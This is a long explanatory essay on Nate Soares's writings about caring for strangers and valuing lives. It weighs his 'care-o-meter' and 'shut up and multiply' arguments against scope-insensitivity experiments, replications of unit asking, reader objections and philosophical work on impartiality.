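# Nate Soares on caring about the wider world and the value of a life

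## The three essays and the experiments behind them

Nate Soares works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence. He became its executive director in 2015 and is now its president. He also writes a blog, Minding Our Way, much of it about how to stay motivated without relying on guilt. In 2014 and 2015 he published three essays on ethics there. They cover how a person can care about billions of strangers without feeling much for them, why anyone would want to, and what one of those lives is worth.

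Soares considers himself an effective altruist, part of a movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to find the ways of helping others that do the most good. In *Altruistic Motivations* (reposted in 2019), he describes the movement as being about "figuring out how to do good better". In practice, this often means giving a fixed share of one's income to the charities that save the most lives per dollar, which involves comparing large numbers of people whom the donor will never meet.

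Soares posted the earliest of the three essays, *On caring*, to the Effective Altruism Forum on 6 October 2014 and, the same month, to LessWrong, a discussion site for people who want to reason better. He argues that nobody's feeling of concern can grow to match the size of the world's problems, so anyone who wants to act on their real size has to trust arithmetic over feeling. *The value of a life* followed on 16 February 2015. In it, he argues that anyone who wants to save lives on a limited budget must put a price on them, and that this price reflects what saving a life costs today, which is far less than a life is worth. When he cross-posted the essay to the Forum, he explained that he had written it mainly for people outside the effective altruism movement.

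*Caring about something larger than yourself*, published in May 2015, is the latest of the three essays. Soares argues in it that people who lack strong feelings for strangers can still choose to care about them, because they think it unfair to favour people by accident of time and place. The essay is part of *Replacing guilt*, a series he began on 19 April 2015 under the username So8res. He wanted to help people stop using guilt as a motive altogether and replace it with intrinsic motivation. The series page lists the other two essays as related reading. *Book Review: Replacing Guilt, On Having Something to Fight For* calls the series a classic among rationalists, as LessWrong's regulars are known.

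*On caring* rests on Soares's claim that his "care-o-meter", his word for the gut feeling of concern, stops rising beyond about 150 people. He ties this to scope insensitivity (also called scope neglect), the tendency to value a problem nearly the same whether it affects few people or many. Psychologists and economists have run experiments on this for decades, and the results are more mixed than that definition suggests.

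### The bird study

In the best-known experiment, William Desvousges and colleagues asked three groups of people how much they would pay to save migrating birds from drowning in uncovered oil ponds. The groups heard that the money would save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds, and their answers came to $80, $78 and $88 respectively. The offer per bird fell from four cents to less than a twentieth of a cent. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded what became MIRI, retold the result in *Scope Insensitivity* (2007), and Soares's readers mostly know it from there.

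Yudkowsky collects several more results of the same kind. Toronto residents would pay little more to clean up every polluted lake in Ontario than to clean up those in one region. Residents of four western American states would pay only 28% more to protect all 57 local wilderness areas than to protect one. The same pattern appears when human lives are at stake. When Richard Carson and Robert Mitchell raised the supposed death rate from chlorinated drinking water about 600-fold, from 0.004 to 2.43 deaths a year per 1,000 people, the amount people would pay rose only from $3.78 to $15.23.

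To put these results on one scale, suppose that the amount a person offers grows as *N* to the power *a*, where *N* is the size of the problem. Someone whose offers rose in proportion to *N* would have *a* = 1, and someone who ignored *N* would have *a* = 0. Comparing the smallest and largest groups of birds gives *a* ≈ 0.02. The wilderness areas give about 0.06 and the drinking water about 0.22. So doubling the number of birds adds a little over 1% to the offer, while doubling the risk in the water adds about 16%. These exponents are only a way to compare the results, since two points can't establish that a power law is the right curve. Yudkowsky summarizes the literature as showing a logarithmic pattern, in which offers rise by equal steps as the problem multiplies. "Insensitive" therefore covers both people who seem to ignore the number and people who respond to it, but much less than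 proportionally.

Yudkowsky gives two explanations for these answers. The first, which Daniel Kahneman and colleagues proposed, is that people picture one exhausted bird with its feathers soaked in oil, and their feeling about that picture determines how much they will pay. The picture is the same for 2,000 birds as for 200,000. The second is that people are buying moral satisfaction. They pay until they feel they have done their part, and how much that takes depends on their temperament and their bank balance. One commenter on the essay thinks that both are probably at work and that it would be hard to design an experiment to separate them.

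Soares's argument needs something like the first explanation, in which people judge a quantity by a feeling that doesn't reflect it accurately. But on a third reading, the people in the survey made no mistake, because what they would pay depends on their budget as well as on the swans. A reader of Yudkowsky's essay pointed out that somebody who would pay $100 to save ten swans would have to pay $1,000,000 to save 100,000 at the same rate, and most people don't have $1,000,000. Each further dollar is also harder to give up, since the first $100 means missing a night out and the first $100,000 takes a large part of one's savings.

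The budget point is correct, and it shows that a sensible answer need not be strictly proportional to the number of birds. It explains the actual figures less well. A person who offers $80 for 2,000 birds can't always find $8,000 for 200,000, but could usually find $150, and the average offer rose by only $8. The same reader's other suggestion seems stronger. People may be working out their fair share of the cost instead of what the birds are worth to them. If a tenth of the public gave $50 each, that would probably pay for covering the ponds, so $50 would be the right contribution however many birds land there. If so, the survey answers shouldn't be treated as valuations of a bird.

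The design is another reason for caution. Each respondent saw only one of the three numbers, so the inconsistency appears only when researchers compare the groups. Someone who sees only the figure 20,000 has nothing to compare it with and just registers it as a lot of birds. Soares describes the same effect in *On caring*, where he says that a star the size of a million Earths and one the size of a billion Earths feel equally big to him unless he has just heard the smaller figure. Desvousges and colleagues meant their study as a test of contingent valuation, the survey method in which researchers ask what people would pay for something that has no market price. Flat answers are at least as much evidence against that method as against the respondents' capacity to care.

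### Asking about one before asking about many

If people have trouble because they have nothing to compare the number with, giving them a comparison should help. Christopher Hsee and colleagues (2013) tried this with a technique they called unit asking, in which donors say what they would give to help one member of a group before saying what they would give to help the whole group. The technique is a natural test for Soares's essay because his remedy also starts with one individual. His character Daniel decides what one oiled bird is worth to him and multiplies by the number of birds.

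*A New Way To Increase Charitable Donations* (Simmons, 2013) describes the original scenario, in which a kindergarten principal wants to buy Christmas gifts for 20 pupils from poor families. When Hsee and colleagues asked some people how much they would give for one child and others how much they would give for all 20, the two groups offered nearly the same, about $15 and $18. When they asked the same people both questions, starting with the one child, the offer for all 20 rose sharply. Across three experiments, two of them in the field with real appeals, donors who had first thought about one person gave between 1.65 and 4.44 times as much as donors who had not.

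Simmons, a psychologist who writes for the replication blog Data Colada, repeated the hypothetical version twice. He first rebuilt the materials from the published description and tested about 100 people in each condition, then used the original materials with about 150. Unit asking raised donations both times, though the first result missed the usual threshold for significance (*p* = .089). The effect, measured as the gap between group averages divided by the spread of the answers, was 0.24 in the first replication and 0.48 in the second, against 0.88 in the original, which had only about 45 people per condition. A later replication divided 1,039 Americans among appeals for the children's gifts, koalas rescued from a fire, and forest fires in 20 places. Across the three appeals, people who first thought about a single child, koala or place offered an average of $15.03 for all 20, against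 $8.25 for the rest, and the increase did not differ significantly between appeals.

More important for Soares, Simmons's participants offered less for one child than for 20, even when different people answered the two questions. The difference was large in the first replication and smaller, but still significant, in the second. So Simmons did not reproduce the flat response that Hsee and colleagues had found in the same scenario and taken as their starting point. One child against 20 is also well within the range that Soares thinks the care-o-meter can handle, so his account would lead us to expect Simmons's result rather than Hsee's.

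None of this shows whether unit asking makes people respond to the size of a group, because everyone in the kindergarten scenario who gave to the group gave to a group of 20. A donor who offers more after the question about one child may have thought about how many children there are, or may have offered more just because they answered two questions in a row. To find out which, a researcher has to vary the size of the group and see whether donations change with it.

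In *Investigating (Sequential) Unit Asking*, Maier, Caviola and colleagues (2023) ran four studies with 2,045 participants. They found no evidence that people offered more to larger groups, whether or not they were first asked about one individual, a method called unit asking. Unit asking raised donations, but the increase was no bigger when there were more people to help. A longer version, which asks about one person, then several, then more, up to the whole group, raised more money than ordinary unit asking in three of the four studies. It did not make donations track the size of the group either.

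The donors put a figure on one person but didn't multiply it by the number of people. This is rather discouraging for anyone who hoped that Daniel's reasoning would come naturally after the first step, though the technique is still useful to fundraisers.

But Maier and colleagues ran a fifth study, with 537 people, that used contingent valuation instead of asking for donations. People gave higher figures for larger groups, whichever way the researchers put the question. The change of method may explain part of this, since people deciding on a donation may consider what they can afford and what their fair share is, while a valuation lets them say what they think the help is worth. That would fit the swan objection. But the method can't be the full explanation, because the bird study also used contingent valuation, and people there gave about the same figures however many birds were at stake.

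The setting of the first question also matters. Another research team asked Americans to imagine setting policy for an aid organisation and to rate, from 0 to 100, how strongly they wanted to support projects against schistosomiasis, a parasitic disease. In the first experiment (963 people), some participants rated a smaller project before the main one, which would help one child and three adults. This backfired, as they gave the main project 67 on average, compared with 72 in the comparison groups. In a second experiment, with 1,338 people and a main project that would help 20, rating a single-person project first again lowered ratings when the 20 were all children or all adults, but made no difference when the group was mixed.

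In the third experiment (1,141 people), the researchers varied how the question about one child was linked to the question about the group. Some participants rated a project for one child and then a separate project for 20 children. Others learned about the 20 first, thought about one of *those* children, and then rated help for all of them. Only the second arrangement raised the average rating for the group, to 87, compared with 82 for people who rated the group alone and 80 for people who saw two projects. A likely reason is that people who have just backed one project feel that some of the money is gone or that they have already done their part. Still, Johnson and Finkel (2023) found a clear unit-asking effect when they asked what the United States should spend to prolong one American life and then, as a separate action, 100 American lives, so a single project may not be necessary. A weakness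 of the aid experiments is that the researchers found their money measure unreliable and relied on the motivation ratings.

The evidence supports a narrower claim than the one Soares makes. The amount people say they would give often doesn't keep pace with the number who need help, and sometimes barely changes with it. Prompting them to think about one individual first doesn't reliably fix this. But the experiments recorded offers and ratings, while Soares's claim is about a feeling that stops growing at around 150 people, and none of the experiments tested that threshold. The size of the gap also depends on whether people see one number or two, whether they are giving money or judging worth, and whether the one child they think about is among the 20.

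## "On Caring": from one oiled bird to the world's problems

In *On caring*, Soares writes that he cares about every person alive, because a death is no less tragic when it happens far away or when he isn't responsible for it. His feelings don't match that belief, and he expects that saving one life would feel about as good as saving the world.

Soares compares caring to courage. Brave people do the right thing despite their fear, and he thinks someone can likewise care about the world by doing the right thing without a matching feeling. So he uses "caring" for both a feeling and a way of acting, and much of the disagreement over the essay is about how the two are related.

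### Why Daniel gives the birds nothing

Soares first describes three people who give for social reasons. Alice, a software engineer, hands $20 to a street fundraiser for Doctors Without Borders, partly out of guilt, and avoids eye contact the next month. Bob gives $100 to the ALS Association because a friend nominated him for the Ice Bucket Challenge and he is too busy to do it. Christine gives a few hundred dollars to a breast cancer charity because her sorority wants to raise more than a rival one. Soares is glad they gave, but notes that all three were responding to the people around them and only slightly to what the charities do. They would probably find it rude if somebody asked why they don't give away everything they have.

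Daniel is a student who meets a fundraiser for oiled birds shortly after the Deepwater Horizon spill. He knows that his brain is bad at large numbers, so he pictures one bird on the beach that he could save with three minutes of washing. He decides that he would spend the three minutes, or pay at least $3 for someone else to do it, and not only because he has imagined the bird in front of him. Then he follows Yudkowsky's slogan "shut up and multiply", which means valuing one case and multiplying by the number of cases, whatever the gut says. He concludes, "with growing horror", that saving the birds is worth at least two months of hard work or $50,000 to him.

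Soares says only that there were thousands and thousands of birds. At $3 each, $50,000 pays for about 16,700. Washing that many at three minutes apiece takes 833 hours, so Daniel would have to work about 14 hours every day to finish in two months. In two months of 40-hour weeks, he could wash only about 7,000. The two rates don't match well either, since $3 for three minutes comes to $60 an hour, which is more than most students earn. The $50,000 and the two months are therefore best read as loose lower bounds, which is how Soares presents them. Both are far more than Alice or Bob gave, which is all his argument needs.

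Daniel then asks himself what hunger, war, disease and the future of humanity must be worth to him if oiled birds are worth this much. He concludes that they are worth more money and time than he has, and realizes that he therefore can't spend even $3 on a bird. He still thinks the bird is worth $3, and that people spend $3 on plenty of things that are worth less. But the opportunity cost is too high, because the same $3 could go to something more urgent.

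The size of the spill does not directly affect this last step. Daniel's $3 saves one bird whether the oil reached 2,000 birds or 200,000, so whether he should spend it there depends on what else $3 would buy. By multiplying, he can see how much solving the whole problem would be worth, and that his money would run out long before he had saved every bird. To choose between causes, he also needs to know how much good a dollar does in each, and the essay has no figures for that.

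So Daniel gives the birds nothing, as he would have if he had ignored the fundraiser, but his reason is different. Before, he had never considered giving up everything to work on such a problem as a real possibility. Now he takes the idea seriously and holds back only because there are too many other problems to deal with first. An observer couldn't see this change until Daniel did something about one of those other problems, and Soares ends the story before that, with the hope that Daniel will discover effective altruism.

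### Manual control without guilt

Soares advises people to stop letting feelings guide their actions and "switch over to manual control", which means doing what Daniel did with the bird and acting on the result. He believes that prominent altruists such as Gandhi, Mother Teresa and Nelson Mandela worked this way because they had learned not to trust their feelings, not because they felt more than the rest of us. He offers no evidence for this claim.

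Soares admits that he doesn't really know what people should do once they have switched. He suggests the Giving What We Can pledge, whose members promise a share of their income to effective charities, along with the charity evaluator GiveWell, MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute, then a research centre at Oxford. One LessWrong reader thought the real answer was political change, and pointed out that Gandhi and Mandela had both worked mainly in politics. The multiplication doesn't rule this out, since a large total is a reason to look for whatever works best, which might not be a charity.

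Another reader worried that people who ignore their gut and calculate will make serious mistakes if their picture of the world is wrong, and preferred to bring feelings closer to what we know about suffering. When someone replied that Soares probably wouldn't recommend overriding feelings as such, the reader agreed that they had described his view unfairly. I think the reply is mostly right.

 

Daniel still relies on his feelings to get the $3 for one bird. He stops trusting them only when the numbers grow large.

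Soares also says he isn't trying to make anyone feel guilty, because guilt doesn't seem to motivate people for long and he would rather they joined the effort proudly. He instead recommends a kind of desperation, in which you would give your whole life to the world's 100th biggest problem if there weren't 99 bigger ones. It isn't obvious that this desperation is easier to live with than guilt. One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum complained that the essay makes helping others an emotional burden. Another wrote that some people do the same multiplication but are motivated by how good the world could become, and end up acting much like those who think about suffering.

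### Do a thousand birds count a thousand times as much?

A LessWrong commenter objected to the multiplication by retelling the story with money. In this version, Daniel grew up poor and was once overjoyed to find $20 on the pavement. He could make millions as a trader, but he becomes a teacher because he enjoyed tutoring a few children at school. He will teach about 1,000 pupils in his career. His joy at the $20 multiplied by a million would probably far exceed his pleasure in teaching one child multiplied by a thousand, so by this reasoning he ought to go to Wall Street. The conclusion is silly because an extra $20 means much less to a rich man than to a poor boy. Perhaps an extra bird also means less to Daniel once he has saved a lot of them.

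Another commenter replied that the relevant number is how many birds are in trouble altogether. If there are 54,700, saving one leaves 54,699, and saving a thousand more leaves 53,699. Even if the harm doesn't rise in proportion to the number of birds, it would be very odd for the first bird saved to count for much more than a thousandth of the next thousand.

A logarithm makes this easy to check, because it flattens out strongly as numbers grow. If the harm done by *n* oiled birds is ln *n*, then:

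- saving the one bird reduces the harm by ln 54,700 − ln 54,699 ≈ 0.0000183
- saving the next thousand reduces it by ln 54,699 − ln 53,699 ≈ 0.01845

The thousand birds are worth about 1,009 times as much as the one, so Daniel would be off by less than 1% if he multiplied by 1,000. The error is small because 1,000 birds are less than 2% of the total, and a smooth curve is nearly straight over a short stretch. The reply therefore works for an ordinary donor, who can save only a small share of the birds. It doesn't cover Daniel's figure of $50,000 if that is meant to be the value of saving every bird in the spill, because that value depends on the shape of the whole curve.

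It also fails if Daniel's concern depends on how many birds *he* has saved, which is what the first commenter had in mind. Suppose he values saving *k* birds himself at ln(1 + *k*). A thousand birds are then worth only about ten times as much as one. If the first is worth $3, all 16,700 are worth about $42.

The second commenter found it strange to care who pays, since the bird gets washed just as well either way. Someone else said that such a Daniel cares about himself and not about the birds. The objector answered that a person who wants to save more birds surely cares about them in some sense. Many real donors may well be like that Daniel, which would fit Yudkowsky's suggestion that people in the bird study were buying moral satisfaction. But Soares's Daniel would be just as happy to pay someone else to do the washing, and he thinks the bird's survival is worth $3 in itself. For him, and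 for readers who agree with him, the multiplication works well.

Daniel's method doesn't work for some readers. One wrote that he would never spend $3 on a single bird, since he eats chicken, but that he does care about mass deaths of birds because they damage species and nature reserves. Under Daniel's method, he would multiply zero by 16,700 and get zero, though he clearly thinks the spill matters. He values the birds as a group, and adding up the value of individuals can't capture that. This is less of a problem when the victims are human, because few people would value a human life at nothing.

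### Is the care-o-meter broken?

Soares says that Daniel's brain misreports how much he "actually" cares. A commenter on LessWrong called this nonsense. On this view, the care-o-meter is working correctly, and Daniel cares only a little more about 16,700 birds than about one but wishes he cared more. Calling the meter broken is then like calling a thermometer broken because you wish you didn't have a fever.

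The objection is good if caring is a feeling, or a readiness to act on it. Soares's example of the two stars doesn't help him here. A star has a measurable size, so Soares's impression of it can be wrong, but Daniel has no separate quantity of caring for his feeling to be wrong about.

But Soares also says that the feeling doesn't match the *importance* of the situation, and this version of the claim holds up. Daniel judges that one bird is worth $3, and he sees no reason why the next should be worth less. If he also judges that the whole spill is worth $5, his judgments conflict, so he must give one up. Soares assumes he will give up the $5 judgment. Somebody who thinks that later birds matter less has no such conflict, so arithmetic can't show that they are wrong. The essay is therefore more persuasive to readers who already believe that each individual counts equally.

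In May 2025, a LessWrong user who admires the essay posted a long reply explaining why they don't share its intuitions. The user doesn't think all deaths are equally tragic, and finds the death of a child from a preventable disease far worse than that of an 80-year-old who dies peacefully in their sleep. Soares could accept this. He writes that every death is tragic, but that doesn't mean all deaths are equally tragic, and a person can weight deaths differently and still multiply by the number of people affected.

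The writer also has no strong feelings about potential people, and would be indifferent between a world of 800 million people and one of 80 billion, all else being equal. This matters more, because Soares counts quadrillions of possible future people among the stakes. Excluding them still leaves the billions of people alive today, far more than anyone can feel proportionate concern for. But a donor who excludes possible future people has much less reason to put the long-term future ahead of present poverty.

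The reply is strongest on what a life is for. Its author could also spend a whole lifetime on mathematics, novels, music or travel and still not have enough time. On this view, helping others is one goal among several, so it is fine to give now and then, as Alice, Bob and Christine do. Daniel's only stated reason for not dropping everything to fight one problem is that other problems are more pressing. He never considers that he might want to do something besides helping, such as writing a novel. Soares says people needn't share his outlook to be good, but he doesn't say how much of a life the world's problems should take up, and the multiplication can't settle that.

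The reply is weaker where its author suggests that most people are fairly happy, so it feels a bit silly to think of them as suffering. The author admits spending about five minutes on the data, which included hardly any figures for sub-Saharan Africa.

### Feeling torn

People who pass over someone nearby to help more people far away can seem cold. Chappell (2019), in *Overriding Virtue*, argues that they may be showing a virtue he calls abstract benevolence. When the most noticeable need isn't the most pressing, people with this virtue are disposed to let impartial reasons override or redirect their natural tendency to put the noticeable need first. Ideal people wouldn't need the virtue, because they would feel distant needs as strongly as near ones. Chappell quotes Bertrand Russell, who thought a few people can be moved by statistics. Soares thinks nobody's feelings can keep up with the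 scale of the world's problems.

Chappell takes his main example from the philosopher Michael Slote. Rescuing some trapped miners would use up money that could instead buy safety equipment and save more miners later. Slote thinks a compassionate person would rescue the trapped miners. Chappell replies that if people didn't know which of the miners they would be, they would choose the equipment, because it gives them a better chance of living.

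Chappell thinks it would be a mistake to redirect all our sympathy to the greater need, so that we could walk past a local soup kitchen with no more regret than an investor who has found a better fund. In his view, people aren't interchangeable in the way that two £20 notes are. The needs of those we don't help are outweighed, but they still matter, so we should feel torn.

This is a useful correction to Soares's line that "our feelings lie to us". If Chappell is right, Daniel's pity for the bird at his feet is an accurate response to that bird, and it misleads him only if he lets it decide where his money goes. Soares comes close to this view when he has Daniel insist that the bird is still worth $3. Chappell also puts limits on impartiality that Soares doesn't mention. Impartiality applies to what we do for strangers after we have met our obligations to our families, and it may leave an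 abstractly benevolent person plenty of room for personal projects, such as writing the novel.

### How far the essay has spread

Effective altruists feature *On caring* prominently in their introductory material. In March 2026 the essay was the first reading on scope sensitivity in *The effectiveness mindset*, the opening chapter of the Effective Altruism Handbook. Readers were still commenting on Dalton's (2022) introduction to the chapter in September 2026. The essay was also listed first among the *Featured articles* on the movement's main website in August 2026, ahead of pieces by Max Roser and Will MacAskill. In November the site's *Resources* page still recommended the Handbook to people who wanted to go deeper, and the EA Forum's library included both the Handbook and Soares's series on guilt.

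Readers often describe the essay as moving. One Forum commenter called it among the best short statements of effective altruism and said many others in the movement agreed. Macic, who lives in Bosnia and Herzegovina, writes in *"On caring" review* that it was the first text he read on this philosophy and the one that has stayed with him most. He read it while applying twice for the Atlas Fellowship and once for the Non-trivial Fellowship. He hopes to give away part of his earnings, though he notes that giving is riskier in a country where most people live pay cheque to pay cheque and another war is possible.

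All this is good evidence that many newcomers come across the essay and that some of them love it, but much weaker evidence that it changes what people do. The people who write about it are mostly those it moved, and Macic was already interested in effective altruism when he read it. He says that he thinks differently about large numbers and hopes to give later, but he doesn't report a donation. No survey seems to have asked effective altruists whether *On caring* led them to give more or to change careers. Even if one did, people who had joined the movement for other reasons might credit an essay they happened to read at the time. A randomized trial could avoid this by giving some newcomers *On caring* and others a different introduction, then comparing their donations a year later.

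## "Caring about something larger than yourself": why count strangers

Daniel's multiplication can't persuade anyone who puts no value on a distant stranger. In *Caring about something larger than yourself*, Soares writes for people who say this is true of them and wonder why anyone would want to start valuing strangers.

Many people suffer from what Soares calls listless guilt, a vague sense that they ought to be doing something else, for example after twelve hours of video games. He advises them to find something to care about. Their guilt will then at least be about something specific, which he thinks makes it easier to replace with a better motive. Parents can usually name something at once, but some people without children see no point in caring about everybody and ask him "Why?" He replies by explaining why *he* wanted to care about strangers. If someone really cares only about their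 friends, he doesn't think it is his place to change that.

### Feeling and caring

Soares suspects that most people who say they care only about those close to them are confused. One friend told him this but made online privacy one of his top priorities. When Soares asked why, the friend decided that he valued the freedom of people in general. The friend then noticed the inconsistency and added that he valued it only for the pleasant feeling it gave him.

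Earlier in the series, Soares describes a way to test claims like that last one. You live alone in the woods with a dog you raised from a puppy. A psychologist offers you a dollar to let him shoot it. He will then erase your memory of the deal and alter your perceptions so that you still see a living dog. Soares says most people refuse. Anyone who wanted only the pleasant feeling of having a dog would take the dollar, because the feeling would be the same. Similarly, if the friend would object to secret mass surveillance even if he were guaranteed never to find out about it, he wants more than a feeling.

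Privacy is still an awkward example, because rules that protect strangers' messages protect his own too. Paying for something that only strangers could use would be better evidence that he cares about them.

Soares thinks people look for affection towards strangers, don't find any, and conclude that they don't care. He too has deeper feelings for his friends than for strangers. But as in his earlier essay, he thinks people can care about others without feeling affection for them, and can care nearly as much about strangers as about friends.

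### Siding with fairness

That leaves the question of why anyone would want to act this way. Soares's own reasons go roughly like this:

1. He has strong feelings for his friends, and he bristles at rivals and outsiders.
2. He also has a quieter "sense of aesthetics" that favours fairness and compassion, and he dislikes caring more about some people because of "a trivial coincidence of time and space".
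3. The two conflict, and he wants to resolve inconsistencies in himself.
4. When he considers where each comes from, the strong feelings look like leftovers from tribal life, while fairness seems central to what he values.
5. He therefore sides with fairness and chooses to care about strangers.

He doesn't think this is a knock-down argument. Someone else could find the same conflict in themselves and give up fairness instead.

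The second step assumes that fairness requires equal concern for everyone. Without that assumption, a preference for fairness doesn't conflict with loving your friends more. Many people understand fairness differently. They expect a judge to treat friends and strangers alike, but think it fair for parents to put their own children first, as long as other parents may do the same. Someone with this view could dislike unfairness as much as Soares does and have no conflict to resolve.

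The fourth step has a different problem, since evolution presumably gave Soares his sense of fairness as well as his tribal feelings. He more or less admits this when he describes his mind as the product of a blind process that left him with everything he values, along with some junk. So he can't reject the tribal feelings just because they evolved.

Some philosophers have tried to show that evolution does discredit only one side. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick thought that reason supports both looking after yourself and promoting everyone's good, and he found no way to choose between them. In *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*, De Lazari-Radek and Singer (2012) respond to this problem by arguing that evolution explains why we favour ourselves and our relatives, but not why anyone believes that everybody's good matters equally. If so, learning about evolution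 should make us less confident in the first attitude but not the second.

Kahane (2014), in *Evolution and Impartiality*, grants them this for the sake of argument but replies that their reasoning would also discredit beliefs that impartiality depends on. Treating everyone's good equally gives us no guidance until we know what is good or bad for people, and an obvious place to start is that pain is bad. But evolution explains that belief better than almost any other, since animals that enjoyed injury would have left few descendants. If such an origin discredits a belief, we lose our grounds for thinking that suffering is bad, and impartiality then gives us no guidance.

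Others have questioned whether impartiality escapes evolutionary debunking. Andes (2019) argues in *Sidgwick's Dualism of Practical Reason, Evolutionary Debunking, and Moral Psychology* that evolutionary arguments threaten benevolence too. Crisp (2025), in a paper also called *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*, accepts that a strong feeling can't by itself justify putting our own children first, but points out that it can't by itself justify universal benevolence either. He has nonetheless come to share some of de Lazari-Radek and Singer's doubts about self-interest, mainly because he finds it hard to see why it should matter so much which person is *me*.

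These objections apply less to Soares, because he doesn't claim that fairness is an objective truth, only that he is more loyal to it. But then the evolutionary story adds very little support to his argument. When he calls his tribal feelings arbitrary, he mostly means that he doesn't endorse them, and a person who does endorse them can hear the same story without changing their mind.

Soares's endorsement is enough to explain his own choice. It may also help readers who share his preference but hadn't noticed that it could settle the matter. For anyone else, wanting to be consistent is a reason to give up one side of the conflict, but it doesn't determine which. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith considered a related idea in 2023, that people who don't believe in objective moral truths might do ethics because they like their values to be systematic. He thought the idea might have some merit,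 but that it didn't fully capture what matters to him about ethics.

Not everyone who wants to do good starts from fairness. *On 'On Caring'*, the long May 2025 reply to Soares's first essay, attributes the wish to do good to "the appeal of a good hack", because big problems are still unsolved and it is satisfying to make broken systems work better.

### Seeing people as frightened animals

Deciding to care about people doesn't make them less annoying, and Soares admits that he sometimes looks at them and sees idiots. He thinks most of us find it easier to feel for animals. Suppose a passer-by rescues you from a homeless man who is mugging you. Now suppose the threat is a growling stray dog, and the passer-by rescues you by kicking it. Many readers will feel sorrier for the dog than for the man.

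Soares has a theory about this, which he says he isn't sure of, based on Susan Blackmore's account of the "Machiavellian intelligence" hypothesis that human brains developed through an arms race in outwitting one another. He conjectures that we automatically see other people as possible schemers but don't suspect a puppy in the same way. He cites no experiment linking this to compassion. A simpler explanation, that we feel sorry for creatures we can't blame, fits his examples just as well, since a stray dog, unlike most muggers, doesn't know any better.

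The exercise he recommends doesn't depend on the theory. Every so often, he tries to see the people around him as he would see a puppy that snaps because it is cornered. Someone once suggested that he picture people with angel's wings, but he prefers to picture monkeys trying to convince themselves that they are comfortable in a civilization very unlike the savanna. He knows that some people find this demeaning, but it helps him stop treating others as rivals. The exercise seems better suited to calming down than to settling a dispute, since adults usually want to be held responsible for what they do.

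The LessWrong reader who wanted to bring feelings closer to what we know about suffering, including the suffering we cause, called that approach "Carlsmith-style" caring and overriding your gut "Soares-style" caring. The subtitle of *Killing the ants* (Carlsmith, 2021), an essay about an infestation at home, suggests the attitude: "If you kill something, look it in the eyes as you do."

The labels don't fit this essay, because Soares acts against his feelings when he sides with fairness and then uses the puppy to change those feelings. The reader partly acknowledged this by saying that *Replacing guilt* already contains much of what Carlsmith-style caring needs.

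### A reader who doesn't care about strangers

Months earlier, in the comments on *On caring*, Soares had talked with a reader, posting as shminux, who didn't seem to care about distant strangers. Shminux cared about family, friends and some other acquaintances. Bad things far away made shminux sad, but equally so whether they happened to one person or a billion. Yet shminux had spent a lot of time helping strangers online with maths and physics, and enjoyed it, without feeling any duty to fix education as a whole.

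Shminux thought it best for people to pursue different things, since nobody knows whether poets, mathematicians or poverty campaigners will do most for humanity in the long run. Soares called this a cop-out. If everyone tried to do the most good, they would often spread out anyway as the best opportunities filled up, and in an emergency they shouldn't. He then offered three questions to anyone who wanted to try seeing things his way:

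- Do you care only about your present friends, or also about people who *could* be your friends?
- If aliens at war with humanity captured a human family and tortured them for fun, would it make your blood boil?
- You probably wouldn't push a friend in front of a trolley to save ten strangers. But suppose that you, a friend and ten strangers are about to face that choice, and nobody knows yet who will have which role. If everyone else agreed, would you sign a contract that commits the pusher to push?

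The contract is a very good deal. With 12 people and equal chances of every role, you have a 10 in 12 chance of dying if nobody pushes and a 1 in 12 chance if the pusher keeps the agreement. Your friend's chances improve just as much. But someone who cares about nobody else would sign too, so signing doesn't show that you care about the strangers. Donors in rich countries also already know that they aren't on the track. Soares goes well beyond the self-interest that is enough to make someone sign when he says that he cares about others partly because he would want them to care about him if the positions were reversed.

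The alien example may show only that a common enemy brings people together. But Soares says he has a similar feeling about disease and war, which are "messing with my people". He compares it to how he teases his brother but won't let anyone else do it.

Other readers mostly argued over the first question. One said that you could befriend any given person but not everyone, so you shouldn't multiply your concern for a friend by the whole population. Someone asked why it should matter which of two people you happened to befriend. The first reader answered that we can care about only so many people, and that our friends are the ones we met before we reached that limit.

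Another reader described friendship as an alliance in which people tacitly agree to keep time and attention for each other, so a friend can ask for help and expect to get it, while a potential friend can't. A different commenter applied this idea to charity, arguing that if he spends his savings on mosquito nets and his family then has to bail him out of some disaster, he has in effect taken their money and spent it on something they wouldn't have chosen.

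These are good reasons to do more for friends, but they don't show that strangers count for little. A commenter who thought everyone should count equally distinguished how much we value people from how much we do for them. You can usually help your friends better than a stranger can, so you can spend more time on them without thinking they matter more.

This defence justifies much of ordinary friendship, but not the way we actually spend our money. An opponent observed that if you really valued everyone equally, you would help somebody in deep trouble with their mortgage before paying your own. The commenter agreed that we ought to give much more than we do, and saw nothing absurd in that. When asked whether a mother should value a stranger's child as much as her own, the commenter said yes, but that she should do so by valuing other children more rather than valuing her own less.

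### Multiply or divide?

Wei Dai, a computer engineer and LessWrong regular, had asked in 2010 why people should scale their concern up from individuals to humanity and not down from humanity to individuals. *Shut Up and Divide?* began with his lack of interest in Amanda Knox, an American student whose murder conviction in Italy troubled many of the site's readers. He realized that he had been doing Yudkowsky's multiplication in reverse. His concern for humanity as a whole was limited, so he had decided that it was crazy to care much about random individuals.

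If Daniel's gut puts the whole spill at $80, he could divide that among the 16,700 birds and value each at about half a cent. That would be just as consistent as multiplying the value he puts on one bird by the number of birds, and Wei Dai asked why anyone should prefer multiplying.

The two rules often lead to the same behaviour here. Daniel multiplies and still gives the birds nothing. But the rules differ on what he should do with the money he kept.

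In *Questioning the Foundations of EA*, Wei Dai (2022) brought the argument to effective altruists, many of whom he thought had never seen it. He believes it also counts against Peter Singer's argument that if you would ruin your shoes to save a child drowning in a pond, you should pay as much to save a child far away. He thinks the apparent symmetry should leave us uncertain, and he doesn't recommend dividing.

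One commenter said they often don't want to help strangers but *want to want to*, and have no matching wish to care less. The wish to want to help is very close to Soares's quiet preference for fairness, and it has the same limit, because it settles the question only for people who have it. The commenter also admitted to having argued unfairly for effective altruism by asking people to generalize from their occasional desire to help strangers and never from their much more common lack of interest.

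Another reply was that our feelings evolved in groups of at most a few hundred people, so we should trust them at that scale and extend them to the modern world. Wei Dai answered that our ancestors also dealt with neighbouring tribes and evolved to care much less about them, which is why they raided and fought them. This leaves unclear why we should scale up the compassion but not the contempt.

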